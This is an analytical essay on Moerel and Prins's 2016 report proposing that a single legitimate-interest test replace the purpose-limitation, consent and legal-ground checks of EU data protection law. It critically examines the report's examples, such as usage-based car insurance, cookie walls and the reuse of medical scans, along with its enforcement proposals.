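# Moerel and Prins's "Privacy for the Homo Digitalis": the case for a single legitimate-interest test in data protection

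## The 2016 report and the law it set out to change

*Privacy for the Homo Digitalis* (2016) is a report on European data protection law by Lokke Moerel and Corien Prins, law professors at Tilburg University in the Netherlands. Under European law, a company has to pass several tests before it may use information about people. Moerel and Prins want to replace them with a single test of whether a legitimate interest justifies the use. They wrote the report in Dutch, as *Privacy voor de homo digitalis*, for the Dutch Lawyers Association (Nederlandse Juristen-Vereniging). In May 2016 they posted a 98-page English version on SSRN, an online archive for research papers.

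Such a report is called a *preadvies* in Dutch. It is a non-binding position paper that members debate at the association's annual meeting. According to Ten Kroode, Noyon and colleagues (2017) in *Afscheid van de klassieke procedure?*, the authors at the 2017 meeting gave short opening statements, another professor responded, and the members voted by smartphone on propositions that the authors had drafted. For 2016 the association chose "homo digitalis", digital man, as its theme and printed four reports in that year's proceedings. Mireille Hildebrandt wrote on data-driven intelligence in criminal law, Eric Tjong Tjin Tai on private law, Gerrit-Jan Zwenne and Aernout Schmidt on administrative law, and Moerel and Prins on the relation between people and companies.

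Both authors had practical experience of the subject. Prins served from 2008 to 2013 on the Scientific Council for Government Policy, which advises the Dutch government, and was responsible there for *iOverheid*, a report on digitalisation inside the state. Moerel combined the Tilburg chair with a position at the American law firm Morrison & Foerster, where she advised multinationals on privacy and security rules. In an earlier article, *On the Death of Purpose Limitation*, Moerel and Prins cite their experience of teaching practitioners and working with companies as evidence that most people miss the distinctions between the legal tests. This testimony is useful, but part of it comes from someone who advised the kind of company that the proposal would regulate.

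They finished the report on 31 December 2015. Earlier that month EU negotiators had agreed the text of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which legislators adopted in April 2016 and which has applied since May 2018. The law in force while they wrote was older: the Data Protection Directive of 1995 and the Dutch statute that implemented it. Their criticism covers both, because in their view the GDPR kept the same system of tests. They also knew that they were too late to influence the new text, and that part of their proposal would need a treaty change, since the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights itself contains the rule that data may serve only specified purposes. (The same article of the Charter names consent as a basis for processing, which arguably puts a second obstacle in their way.)

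### Five checks and six grounds

The duties in this body of law fall mainly on the controller, the company or body that decides why and how to process personal data. "Processing" covers nearly anything one can do with data, from collecting them to destroying them. Moerel and Prins count five checks that a controller had to make:

1. It must have an explicit and lawful purpose.
2. It may collect no more data than that purpose requires, and keep them no longer (data minimisation).
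3. It must have a legal ground, one of six reasons that the law accepts for processing.
4. For special categories of data, such as health, religion or race, it must have a specific, narrower ground.
5. It may not use the data again in a way that is incompatible with the original purpose.

Checks 1 and 5 together make up purpose limitation. Lawyers call the reuse in check 5 further processing.

A web shop shows how the checks fit together. The shop asks for a customer's address for the purpose of delivering a parcel and sending a bill. It may not ask how many children the customer has, because it doesn't need to know that for delivery. Its legal ground is the contract of sale. If it records that a customer has a particular illness, it is handling health data and needs a narrower ground, such as explicit consent. If the marketing department wants to use software two years later to predict from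 old orders which customers are about to move house, the shop has to decide whether that use is compatible with the original purpose.

The six legal grounds form a closed list, and a controller needs only one of them. Moerel and Prins identify three as the main ones for the private sector.

| Legal ground | Typical case | Chiefly relevant to companies |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Consent | A visitor agrees to tracking | Yes |
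| (b) Performance of a contract | A shop uses an address to deliver an order | Yes |
| (c) Legal obligation | An employer reports wages to the tax authority | No |
| (d) Vital interest of the person | A hospital treats an unconscious patient | No |
| (e) Public task | A municipality keeps its population register | No |
| (f) Legitimate interest | A shop screens payments for fraud | Yes |

This list was new in 1995. The Directive built on two international instruments, the OECD's privacy guidelines of 1980 and the Council of Europe's Convention 108 of 1981, which required lawful and fair processing but did not set out detailed grounds for it. This history comes from the Article 29 Working Party's *Opinion 06/2014 on the notion of legitimate interests of the data controller* (2014), the document Moerel and Prins rely on most when they explain ground (f).

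Of the three company grounds, only legitimate interest requires a controller to weigh its own interest against that of the people whose data it uses, and this is the difference that matters most to Moerel and Prins's argument. Consent must be genuine, and data processed under a contract must be necessary for it, but grounds (a) and (b) do not in themselves oblige anyone to consider whether the processing is justified given its effect on the person.

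### How the legitimate-interest ground works

Under ground (f) a controller may process data where this is necessary for a legitimate interest of its own or of a third party that receives the data, unless the interests or fundamental rights of the person concerned outweigh it. Moerel and Prins break this into three steps:

1. Does the controller, or the third party, have a legitimate interest?
2. Is the processing necessary for that interest? If the controller could serve the interest in another way, or by less intrusive means, it has to take that route.
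3. Does the person's interest in privacy weigh more heavily than the interest behind the processing?

Suppose the web shop wants to screen payments for stolen credit cards. Preventing fraud is a legitimate interest. If comparing the card with the delivery address catches nearly all fraud, recording everything each visitor looks at fails step 2. If that comparison is not enough, the shop reaches step 3 and has to consider how the extra recording affects its customers, nearly all of whom are honest.

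Step 3 is the hardest, and the statute gave little help with it. Guidance came from the Article 29 Working Party, an advisory body made up of the national privacy regulators, the European Data Protection Supervisor and the European Commission, which the European Data Protection Board replaced in 2018. The Working Party adopted Opinion 06/2014 on 9 April 2014 and, unusually, asked for public comment only afterwards. It explained the exercise in a press release, *Deadline for consultation on Legitimate Interest Opinion extended until 27 June 2014* (2014), by making two points that are in tension: proper use of the ground may prevent over-reliance on consent, but controllers should not stretch it on the assumption that it is less constraining.

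In the Opinion, the regulators treat balancing as an assessment of several factors rather than a simple comparison of two interests. A controller should consider where its interest comes from and whether the public or the community recognises it. It should then consider the effect on people: how sensitive the data are, whether it combines large amounts of data or makes them public, what people could reasonably expect, and how much power it has over them, as with children or employees. The controller then reaches a provisional balance. If the result is in doubt, it can add safeguards that reduce the effect on people, such as replacing names with codes or offering an unconditional right to opt out, and weigh again. Processing that would otherwise fail the test can therefore pass once the controller adds safeguards.

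The Article 29 Working Party had found that countries applied ground (f) very differently, and that some people wrongly treated it as an "open door" for any processing that fitted nowhere else. Others had made it too narrow. Spain, for example, had allowed controllers to rely on it without consent only when the data appeared in public sources. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice held, in *ASNEF and FECEMD*, that member states may not add such conditions. The Court also held that the ground has direct effect, so a party can invoke it before a national court even where the national statute says something else. Ground (f) was therefore already established in law, supported by a court ruling and lengthy guidance from regulators, when Moerel and Prins proposed giving it a larger role.

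### The thesis

Moerel and Prins open with an app that uses your movements and calling patterns to work out whether you are about to get the flu, and tells you which friends to avoid. Many people would frown at a company that offered this. Far more of them would welcome a similar app if the World Health Organization ran it to contain a pandemic, perhaps even if a company operated it on the organisation's behalf. The law starts from the purpose, which in the legal sense is the same in both cases: to map and predict illness. But people's reactions depend more on the interests served than on the purposes, as Moerel writes in *Purpose or Interest*, a short English summary of the argument.

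They therefore argue that legitimate interest should become the single test for collecting, using, reusing and destroying personal data. It would replace purpose limitation in its present form, the other legal grounds, the separate grounds for special categories, and the check on compatible reuse. Consent, a contract and the sensitivity of the data would still count, but as factors in weighing the interests. Data minimisation would remain, but it would be measured against the interest instead of the purpose, so the commercial flu app might be allowed less data than today, or none.

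This is a criticism of purpose limitation as well as of notice and consent, the practice of informing people and having them click "OK". Two of the four items on the list concern purpose limitation. When Moerel and Prins (2017) restated the core of their report for a critic in *Discussie over gegevensbescherming en de 'homo digitalis'*, they began with purpose limitation and then discussed consent as an illustration.

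The two halves also depend on each other, as the "death of purpose limitation" article shows. The Working Party had written that the requirements for a legitimate purpose also apply to a legitimate interest, including the duty to specify it before collecting anything. If so, Moerel and Prins reason, purpose limitation adds nothing where a controller relies on ground (f). It adds something only where the controller relies on consent or contract, which don't require anyone to weigh interests. If those two were no longer independent grounds, a separate purpose test would be unnecessary. This inference holds only if controllers describe their interests as precisely as the law requires them to describe their purposes.

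The report grew out of a dispute over the draft GDPR. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, wanted to let a controller reuse data even for an incompatible purpose if its legitimate interests overrode those of the person. The Working Party and many non-governmental organisations objected that this would make purpose limitation meaningless. Moerel and Prins sided with the Council. The negotiators kept the compatibility check and wrote criteria for it into the regulation. Moerel had already argued for legitimate interest as the central test in a 2014 lecture, and the 2016 report develops that position.

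Moerel and Prins do not want what American writers call a use-based system, in which anyone may collect data and the law restricts only harmful uses. They see much in its favour, but they expect companies and governments would then gather data without limit, for example by placing sniffers (devices that read passing traffic) on telecom networks in case the contents prove useful. Under the single test, a controller would have to justify collecting data as well as using it.

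### Companies only

The Directive covered companies and much of government, and the Court of Justice interpreted it without distinguishing between the two. Moerel and Prins, however, limit their test to companies, and they think it might protect citizens too little against the state.

Moerel and Prins write that a citizen who deals with the state is dealing with a monopolist, and usually has more fundamental interests at stake than a customer does. They mention the American no-fly list, which the government compiles by profiling possible terrorists and which airlines must check before letting anyone board. Another example is a tool in Oregon that estimates for judges how likely a prisoner is to reoffend, which can affect a decision on early release. In such cases an open-ended weighing of interests would not let people predict what the authorities may do with their data, so Moerel and Prins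 want legislation to specify the permitted processing in each case. The GDPR similarly bars public authorities from relying on legitimate interest when they carry out their tasks.

Moerel and Prins admit that the distinction between the state and companies will not always hold. Edward Snowden's disclosures showed how freely governments take data that internet companies hold, often with the companies' cooperation, so what a company may lawfully collect partly determines what a state can get. The monopoly argument is also hard to limit to the state, because few people can simply leave their employer and some online services have no real substitute. For such companies, Moerel and Prins keep the single test and count the company's power over the individual as one of the factors to be weighed.

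## Why the authors said consent and purpose limits had stopped protecting people

Moerel and Prins think the law fails in two ways. Companies process a great deal of data unlawfully, and regulators do little about it even though people object. The law also forbids some uses that would benefit society and carry little risk. They trace this to five faults: purpose limitation no longer restrains companies, people consent out of routine, they cannot control what happens to their data, the special categories of data leave out much that is sensitive, and the legal tests are too complicated to follow. They give survey figures only for the point about control. They argue the others from examples and legal texts, and the point about complexity largely from their own experience.

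### When collecting data is the purpose

When you book a flight, the travel agent asks for your name, address, date of birth and bank account because they are needed to arrange it. The data are a by-product of a service that has nothing to do with data. Purpose limitation works well here because what the agent may ask for depends on the service, which is known in advance. The agent may not ask for your religion, for example, because it isn't needed to book a flight.

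A car insurer that puts a box in its customers' cars first gathers data about how they drive, then looks for correlations, and only then decides which insurance products to develop. Its purpose is to find out what the data are useful for, and almost any fact about driving serves that purpose. Data minimisation therefore excludes little, because it allows whatever data the purpose requires. The insurer also chooses the purpose itself and has a commercial interest in choosing a broad one. Moerel and Prins think the only remaining limit is that the purpose must be lawful, which most such purposes are.

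Most people encounter a milder version of this on websites. A web shop records which products you clicked on but didn't buy, where you lingered and how you moved through the site. It doesn't need this data to give you access to the site, but all of it is relevant if the shop's stated purpose is to analyse visits to improve its services.

This conceptual argument is stronger if regulators let companies describe their purposes loosely. Moerel and Prins reproduce the Article 29 Working Party's reading that a company must define its purpose well enough to delimit the processing. A strict regulator could reject "developing new products" on that basis. Moerel and Prins don't measure how often companies use such descriptions unchallenged.

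### Pay-how-you-drive insurance

Their most detailed example is a pilot that the Dutch insurer Achmea announced in 2015, in which customers would get a discount for sharing their driving data. Another provider, Fairzekering, already sold such insurance. It gives drivers immediate feedback and a financial reason to drive safely, and claims had reportedly fallen sharply. Insurers charge young drivers a high premium as a group, but a careful one can now earn a personal discount.

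The Dutch privacy regulator saw no breach of the law as long as the insurer was open about its purpose, although it said it was still discussing internally whether the development was desirable. Insurers also ask customers for consent in advance. On the regulator's approach, the legal analysis ends once the purpose is lawful and the customer has agreed, but Moerel and Prins think the difficult questions only start at that point.

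Moerel and Prins argue that the box in the car changes how insurers set prices, in reply to the defence that insurers have always charged some groups more than others. Insurers used to look at a few facts, such as age and past accidents, and apply the result to a whole category of drivers. The box records acceleration, speed and cornering in real time, and the insurer uses this data to predict what one particular driver will do. The customer doesn't know how the insurer gets from the data to the prediction. Someone whose driving style correlates with accidents, but who never has one, may pay more without anyone being able to explain why.

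They also doubt that the consent is free. The people most likely to accept monitoring are those who need the discount or don't foresee the consequences. Poorer people could end up living under continuous observation to keep their insurance affordable. The American health insurer Oscar was already giving customers fitness bands and a discount for walking enough steps. Moerel and Prins imagine a customer who is short of steps at the end of the month and walks a few more blocks instead of going to the cinema with friends.

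Moerel and Prins also raise the problem of discrimination. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Test-Achats* (2011) that insurers may not set premiums by sex. Moerel and Prins expect the boxes to show that women drive more carefully on average, so premiums based on that data would again differ between the sexes. One could answer that a careful man would now get the same discount as a careful woman, which he did not under the old tariffs. Their other example is harder to answer. Raising the premium for people of Antillean origin is discrimination, but is it also discrimination to raise the premium for a neighbourhood with many accidents where mostly Antilleans live?

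Finally, they ask whether the insurer could make driving safer by less intrusive means. It could use the box to give drivers feedback, offer training, and reward improvement with perks such as free car washes. They cite research that rewards usually change behaviour more effectively than punishments. This alternative removes the higher premium, but the box would still record every trip.

Moerel and Prins don't say how to strike the balance. They raise these points to start a debate about solidarity that they think politicians and the public have avoided. Without that debate, a company that has to decide whether its interest is legitimate has little guidance.

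### Consent as a routine

Moerel and Prins call notice and consent, as companies now practise it, "mechanical proceduralism". A company collects consent clicks and treats the processing as lawful, though nobody has weighed the interests involved. Moerel returned to the point in a later MoFo Tech blog post, *EU Data Protection Laws Are Not Fit For Purpose*, noting that the EU's highest court had to rule that a pre-ticked box does not count as consent. In Moerel's view, this preoccupation with what is legal distracts people from asking what is legitimate.

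Cookie walls are the clearest example of consent failing to protect people. A cookie is a small file that a website uses to recognise a visitor, and some cookies let companies follow that visitor across other sites for advertising. Dutch law required consent for these tracking cookies, but many sites refused entry to anyone who didn't give it. The telecoms regulator considered such walls undesirable but allowed them. The privacy regulator also allowed them, except on sites with a public function, such as the public broadcaster's catch-up service. Moerel and Prins object that consent is meaningless if people can't use a site without giving it.

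They add that the regulators could have decided otherwise. The EU's e-Privacy Directive lets a site make access conditional on accepting a cookie if the cookie serves "a legitimate purpose". Moerel and Prins think this leaves room to forbid cookie walls for advertising that tracks people across sites, though others often cite the same passage in defence of cookie walls. They also expected consent obtained this way to be invalid under the GDPR, which requires regulators to consider whether a company makes a service conditional on consent to processing that isn't necessary for the service. On pay-how-you-drive, they think the regulator could and should have reached a different result under the existing law.

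If the old rules already allowed regulators to reject cookie walls, at least part of the fault lies with the regulators, and cookie walls are a weaker argument for new law. Bart van der Sloot, whose criticism Moerel and Prins answered in 2017, objected that consent obtained through a cookie wall is already unlawful.

Moerel and Prins also object that the law required consent even for cookies with hardly any effect on privacy, a problem that stricter enforcement would not solve. They argue that people have so little time to sort the harmless cookies from the intrusive ones that nearly everyone accepts them all, including the tracking that most people dislike. They give no figure for this, but it is why they would drop the separate cookie rules altogether.

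### Control that people cannot exercise

The GDPR's drafters wanted individuals to have control over their own data, so they strengthened the duties to inform people and obtain their consent. Moerel and Prins think this cannot work. They cite a 2013 World Economic Forum report, which estimated that an average person would need about 250 hours, or some 30 full working days, to read the privacy policies of all the websites they visit in a year. In a 2015 survey by TNO, a Dutch research institute, half of the respondents said they did not read privacy terms. Of those, 53.5% found them too long, 24.5% found them too difficult, and 16.6% thought companies should present them differently.

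These figures are good evidence that existing notices don't inform people, but weaker evidence that better notices would also fail. Someone who skips a notice because it is too long might read a short one, and the GDPR's drafters relied on this when they required plain language and encouraged standard icons.

Moerel and Prins draw on *The trouble with European data protection law* (2014), by their Tilburg colleague Bert-Jaap Koops. Koops argues that the simpler a company makes its consent procedure, the less people understand what they are agreeing to. Explaining more makes the procedure less convenient, so people click past it. An icon on the flu app might show at a glance that the app uses your location, but not that it also works out which of your friends to avoid. Koops adds that better information is of limited use when most competing services impose similar conditions. He concludes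 that most online processing should rest on grounds other than consent, and is surprised that so few scholars agree. He admits that he exaggerates deliberately, and he doesn't test the trade-off between simplicity and understanding, but it is hard to see how an icon could avoid it.

People also have rights to see, correct and delete their data, but Moerel and Prins consider these almost as ineffective. Some companies require even online customers to make requests by letter, apparently to discourage them, and then reply with a stack of printouts. A connected fridge may involve several companies and have no screen to tell the user about them. Collecting less data can also undermine these rights. A company that recognises returning visitors without knowing who they are intrudes less on their privacy, but the GDPR does not oblige it to gather more data just so that they can exercise their rights,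 so in practice they lose them.

Koops does report one piece of evidence that data protection law can work. In May 2014 the Court of Justice ruled in *Google Spain* that people can ask a search engine to remove certain results for their name. By the end of July Google had received 91,000 requests covering 328,000 web addresses. Koops calls this a glimmer of hope, though he doubts that a company can handle so many case-by-case decisions. Apparently people will use a right when they can see the problem and know whom to ask. With profiling they usually can't see the problem and don't know whom to ask, so the example doesn't show that the law protects people in general, but it does suggest that the law doesn't always fail.

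### Sensitive uses of ordinary data

The law gives extra protection to a fixed list of special categories of data. Moerel and Prins argue that such a list is the wrong basis for extra protection, because sensitivity depends increasingly on how a company uses data and less on the type of data.

Their main example is the American retailer Target, which found that women who suddenly switched to unscented cosmetics were often pregnant, and sent them offers for baby products. A father complained about the offers his teenage daughter was receiving, and she turned out to be pregnant. Nobody would list a purchase of unscented lotion as sensitive data, so the retailer can collect and analyse such purchases under the ordinary rules. The special rules for sensitive data would arguably apply only once Target has predicted a pregnancy, because that prediction is itself information about health.

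A pension administrator records a member's partner and the partner's sex, which reveals the member's sexual orientation. The stricter rules for special categories of data therefore apply, even though the administrator only wants to know who should receive a pension. Passwords and credit card numbers fall outside those categories, although losing them can do a person serious harm.

These examples don't show how often the list goes wrong, but they do show that it goes wrong in both directions, so adding a few more categories would not fix it. Companies also could not use legitimate interest as their ground for processing special categories. For the data that lawmakers considered most sensitive, they often relied instead on consent or a specific contract, neither of which required them to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned.

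### Too many tests

Moerel and Prins base their claim that companies can't follow the system mainly on their teaching and advisory work. They add that the rules end up being ridiculed.

Legal sources give Moerel and Prins some independent support. When a company processes health data with consent, for example, it may also have to satisfy the ordinary grounds, because the Article 29 Working Party held that special categories must never get less protection than ordinary data. But consent is itself an ordinary ground, so this adds nothing. The Working Party therefore relied on the general principles of fairness, necessity and proportionality, and also pointed to consumer law. In Moerel and Prins's view, regulators were adding test after test to reach what amounts to a legitimate-interest requirement. The Dutch Supreme Court had also held in 2011 that processing must remain proportionate even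 when a company asks for consent. This supports the complaint about complexity, but it also means that consent did not free companies from all weighing, although the complaint about mechanical proceduralism might suggest that it did.

Koops describes some outside evidence, an official evaluation of the Dutch data protection statute in 2007 and 2008. The evaluators found that the statute's goals were "not yet fully realised" in practice, but they criticised its vague concepts and open-ended terms, and "legitimate interest" is also an open-ended term. A company may find it just as hard to decide whether its interest outweighs a customer's as to decide whether a new use is compatible with an old purpose.

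### What a right is worth

Moerel and Prins judge the law by a standard taken partly from responsive regulation, the idea that lawmakers should base rules and enforcement on how people and companies actually behave. They borrow two terms from the Dutch legal scholar Willem Witteveen, who wrote that rule-makers lack a sense of reality (knowledge of how rules turn out in practice) and a sense of possibility (an understanding of what rules can and can't achieve). On this view, EU legislators who declare that people should have control over their data also have to find out whether a duty to inform them gives them any.

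The other part comes from the economist Amartya Sen, who argued that a good society enables each of its members to rise above a threshold of "capabilities", the real freedom to choose and to act. Applied to privacy, this means that the value of a right depends on what people can do with it. A right of access is of little use if it produces a stack of printouts. Having a regulator doesn't help much either if it takes up individual complaints only in exceptional cases, as Moerel and Prins say the Dutch one did.

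Moerel and Prins also want the law to protect collective interests, which individual consent leaves out. A careful driver may have good reason to accept a monitoring box in return for a lower insurance premium. But if enough careful drivers do so, the others have to pay more or accept monitoring too, without being asked. This is their strongest reason for not treating consent as sufficient, because it would hold even if everyone read and understood every privacy notice.

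Sen's idea is less help in choosing a replacement. Someone who accepts it could just as well support banning cookie walls and giving the regulator more staff. Requiring a company to weigh interests before it uses a customer's data also doesn't, by itself, give the customer any new capability. Moerel and Prins try to address this by making control part of the weighing. A company would have to show how much real say it gives people over the use of their data and the consequences for them.

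## The single legitimate-interest test and how it decides cases

Under Moerel and Prins's test, a company may collect, use (including for profiling), combine, pass on or destroy personal data if this is necessary for a specified, explicit and legitimate interest of its own or of a third party that receives the data, unless the interests or fundamental rights of the person concerned outweigh that interest.

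Nearly all of this is the existing legitimate-interest ground. The words "specified" and "explicit" come from purpose limitation, but Moerel and Prins apply them to the interest instead of the purpose. The maker of the flu app could no longer just write down "predicting illness" as its purpose. Before collecting anything, it would have to state whose interest the prediction serves, how it weighed that interest against people's privacy, and what safeguards it had put in place.

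Regulators already asked for something similar. The Article 29 Working Party required an interest to be lawful, clear enough to weigh against other interests, and real rather than speculative. A case digest by its successor, the EDPB (2026), still has a separate heading on whether the interest is clearly and precisely articulated. An insurer that records driving data to find out what they are useful for should have difficulty showing that its interest isn't speculative. But Moerel and Prins accept exploratory analysis if the company takes enough safeguards, so they can't read that requirement very strictly.

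### What happens to the old rules

Under the single test, consent alone never justifies processing, but it can still serve as a last safeguard, as either an opt-in or an opt-out. A contract counts as one fact about the company's relationship with the person, along with whether the person is an employee or a consumer and whether the company dominates its market. The more specific the relationship, the less freedom the company will usually have to use the data for other purposes.

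The special categories disappear, and a company has to consider how sensitive the data and their use are in context. Moerel and Prins consider keeping an outright ban for some data, with genetic data as the hardest case, but decide against it because an analysis might link heart attacks to genetic traits and help doctors inform people at risk. They expect companies to lose most cases about sensitive data or vulnerable groups, but they don't think a legislator can list the exceptions in advance.

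Moerel and Prins keep data minimisation, measured against the legitimate interest, but write that it does not necessarily apply to big data, the search for patterns in very large data sets. The company must instead replace names with codes at the source and give very few people the key. It may also have to refrain from using the results for decisions that harm individuals. They similarly relax the duty of accuracy while a company is looking for patterns, which it can do with imprecise data. Once it applies a pattern to a particular customer, it has to get the facts about that customer right.

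The duties to inform people and show them their data are judged by how much control they actually give people. For example, a visitor can click an icon on a personalised advertisement and learn that he is seeing it because he is male, of a certain age and income, and interested in pleasure boats. If he has already bought a boat, he can remove that interest. He gets this information only after the advertisement appears, but it gives him more influence than a privacy policy he hasn't read. Moerel and Prins admit that such tools make little difference when countless companies hold the same data.

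A company has to weigh the interests again for each phase, from collection to destruction. It also considers how it obtained the data and what is at stake for the person, which can range from a harmless free service to their future position in society. Collective interests count on both sides, since society may benefit from the processing but constant tracking can make people less willing to speak freely.

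The company then has to document and publish its reasoning. Moerel and Prins expect publication to discipline companies, because companies will need policies they are willing to defend in public. Moerel and Prins do not assign weights to the factors, and they accept that people will disagree about how much each one should count, such as an insurer's lack of openness.

### How far the tests overlap

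Moerel and Prins defend the abolition of purpose limitation by arguing that the legitimate-interest test already contains it. They set out the criteria side by side in three tables. For the purpose itself the match is close: a purpose must be specified, explicit and lawful, and an interest must be clear, real and lawful. The tables also cover reuse and the impact assessment that the GDPR requires before high-risk processing:

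| Criterion | Reuse (Working Party) | Legitimate interest (Working Party) | Reuse (GDPR) | Impact assessment (GDPR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link between old and new purpose | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Context | Context and reasonable expectations | Reasonable expectations in context | Context and relationship | Necessity and proportionality |
| Type of data and effect on people | Yes | Yes | Yes | Risks to people's rights |
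| Safeguards | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last three rows support their claim, but the first row does not. The criteria for legitimate interest include nothing about the link between the purpose for which a company collected the data and its new purpose, and that link is the core of the rule on reuse. One could reply that reasonable expectations cover it, since people expect a company to use data for the purpose they gave them for. But the Working Party listed the link and the expectations separately. The GDPR's negotiators kept the link in the article itself and moved reasonable expectations to the recitals, the explanatory introduction. (For Moerel and Prins, this move means that both tests will become more objective.)

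Moerel and Prins also think the Working Party implicitly moved towards their position when it changed the order of its tests. It used to check the purpose first and the legal ground second, but it reversed the order in its 2014 opinion on the Internet of Things (everyday objects with sensors that collect and share data). This is thin evidence, because the Working Party still applied both tests and a year later defended purpose limitation against the Council.

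### The flu app

Moerel and Prins use two cases to argue that the single test can be stricter than purpose limitation as well as more lenient. The test is stricter for the flu app, which predicts whom a user should avoid. The app needs to know whom users regularly meet, so they enter the people in their social network. Purpose limitation allows this because all of the information serves the app's purpose. Under the single test, the company must also consider the contacts, who never chose to use the app. The company processes data about their health, and their friends may start to avoid them. Moerel and Prins conclude that the contacts' interests prevail and the app fails the test unless the company does more to protect them.

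Moerel and Prins suggest a notification that tells the contacts about the app and asks them to click "OK". They distrust the same device when websites use it. The situations differ somewhat, because a contact who refuses isn't shut out of a website and is asked about one unusual use of data. But the contact still has to judge a kind of analysis that, according to Moerel and Prins, people can't oversee. If contacts click as routinely as website visitors do, they won't be much better protected.

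The single test's stricter result also depends on comparing it with purpose limitation alone, as Moerel and Prins do. The same law also required a specific ground for processing health data, which for a commercial app like this one would most likely have been explicit consent. The contacts had not given that consent, so the existing law would probably have stopped the app too, and allowed the same remedy.

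The case also gives little support to Moerel's point that people judge such an app by the interest it serves. The effect on the contacts decides the outcome, and the company's commercial interest plays almost no part. The World Health Organization's version would expose contacts in the same way, so its public benefit would have to outweigh that exposure. Applying the test to both versions would have better shown what weighing interests adds.

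### The brain scans

In the lenient case, a start-up has developed an algorithm that estimates how serious a brain haemorrhage is and which treatment would work best. It wants to sell the algorithm to hospitals to support their specialists. To train it, the start-up needs more brain scans with diagnoses than any single hospital has.

The hospitals made the scans to treat patients. Supplying them to a company that is developing a commercial product is a different purpose, and Moerel and Prins consider it incompatible with the first, so purpose limitation forbids it. Under the single test they would allow it. No hospital has the skills, the scans or the money to develop the product alone, and specialists could use it to check their own diagnoses and avoid mistakes. They set these conditions:

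- The start-up secures the analysis well.
- It anonymises the data as far as possible.
- Patients receive information and can opt out.
- The start-up uses the scans only to train the algorithm.

This is a more persuasive case than the flu app, because the benefit is concrete and nobody uses the scans to make decisions about the patients in them. But Moerel and Prins say little about the second step of the test, whether less intrusive means would do. They rule out one hospital working alone, but they don't consider several hospitals working together, or the start-up training its algorithm inside the hospitals so that the scans never leave. Nor do they discuss asking patients for consent, which the existing law would have allowed.

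Moerel and Prins expect the test for reuse and the legitimate-interest test to give the same result in most cases, since the criteria are nearly identical. Here the test for reuse forbids what the legitimate-interest test allows. The results differ because treating a patient and developing a product have little to do with each other (first row of the table), and only the test for reuse counts this against the company. Abolishing purpose limitation would therefore remove a real restriction. Moerel and Prins can defend removing it, because they think it does harm in cases like this one. But the existence of a real restriction is hard to reconcile with their claim that purpose limitation has no independent meaning where legitimate interest applies.

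### Cookies

Moerel and Prins would replace the general consent requirement for cookies with a legitimate-interest test applied to each use. A website could measure its traffic, fight fraud or adapt its own pages to a visitor's preferences without asking for consent, provided it built in privacy protection and didn't keep the data too long. Following visitors across other sites for advertising would fail the test unless the site offered an opt-in or opt-out.

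For this last use, Moerel and Prins think a clear "do not track" button would probably be enough. Legally, that is an opt-out, so it looks weaker than the existing opt-in. They expect it to protect people better than an opt-in that visitors accept out of routine, but they give no data on how many would click it. In a later footnote on the same case, they write that tracking across sites will probably require the person's prior consent. The difference is large for an advertiser, since an opt-out lets it track everyone who does nothing. If Moerel and Prins reach both results in one report, two companies applying the test could easily reach different results too.

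Moerel and Prins recognise that many websites don't want to offer visitors a real choice, so they want browsers to provide the cookie settings. A regulator could supervise the five main browsers of the time far more easily than countless websites, and Moerel and Prins believed browser makers had no commercial interest in the settings. That is a strange claim to make about Google, which makes Chrome and earns most of its money from advertising. Legislators could also impose the same duty on browsers and keep the consent requirement, so the proposal doesn't depend on the single test.

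### Uses that companies may not justify themselves

Although Moerel and Prins call this the "principal (and only)" test, they would not leave every use to it. A company can assess its own product, but it can't see how society changes when many companies do similar things. They therefore argue that the legislator has to rule out some uses, either permanently or for now. Their examples are processing genetic information at the individual level, and pay-how-you-drive insurance and its "pay-how-you-live" equivalent. This is a firmer position than they take on the Achmea pilot, where they mainly raise questions.

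Dutch health insurers were searching anonymised data for early signs of dementia, and Moerel and Prins expect few people to object to that. They find it harder to decide whether an insurer that discovers a telling pattern may then identify the customers who fit it, to warn them or their doctors. The insurer will usually be able to identify them. In one study they cite, researchers could single out 95% of the people in an anonymised set of hourly location data. They therefore argue that rules about whether a company can identify someone are no longer enough, and that the law has to settle whether it may do so. They would certainly forbid identifying people for predictions about who will be society's winners and losers.

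The joint body of European regulators could draw up this list, and national regulators and courts could refine it, though Moerel and Prins consider it ultimately a political task. They don't want regulators to approve projects in advance, because procedural arguments tend to displace discussion of the substance and each approval covers only one case.

These bans bring back some of the fixed rules that the single test was meant to replace. Moerel and Prins earlier rejected a ban on genetic data because nobody can foresee all the exceptions. A ban on individual use alone is narrower, but taken literally it would also stop a company from selling a genetic test to a customer who wants one. Solidarity in insurance, a collective interest, was their best reason for not leaving matters to individual consent. With these bans, they concede that a company weighing interests can't protect it adequately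 either.

### Enforcement

Companies would do the weighing themselves, so it matters a great deal who checks it. Moerel and Prins don't want to leave this mainly to individuals, who seldom know who caused a breach and can rarely prove the harm it did them. They want regulators to act more often on their own initiative, and governments to pay for it. The chairman of the Dutch regulator had just told a newspaper that he had failed to persuade the ministry to fund extra staff for the regulator's new tasks.

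Moerel and Prins also look to private law for enforcement. Interest groups could bring collective actions, and courts could award a fixed sum per person for each breach, so the total would grow quickly in a large group. Competitors could sue each other over privacy breaches, as they can in Germany. In December 2015 the German parliament also allowed consumer organisations to take companies to court. For large numbers of small complaints, Moerel and Prins suggest schemes run by each sector, and point to the British Financial Ombudsman Service, which handled 329,509 complaints in 2014/15.

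Two of Moerel and Prins's proposals go further than the GDPR. The GDPR requires an impact assessment only for high-risk processing and doesn't oblige the company to publish it. They want companies to publish their assessments so that outsiders can challenge the reasoning. The GDPR also requires controllers to practise privacy by design, building protection into the technology by, for example, deleting data automatically or switching data collection off by default. Moerel and Prins would extend this duty to the suppliers of software and infrastructure, so that a regulator could deal with one supplier instead of all its customers. They accept the warning of their Tilburg colleagues Koops and Leenes that software can't capture every legal norm, because many norms need room for interpretation. Weighing interests, for example, requires such interpretation.

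Most of these measures would work just as well under the existing tests, but they matter more under the single test. When a company misjudges an open norm in its own favour, the error will often go unnoticed unless outsiders can read and contest the company's reasoning.

### Before and after the single test

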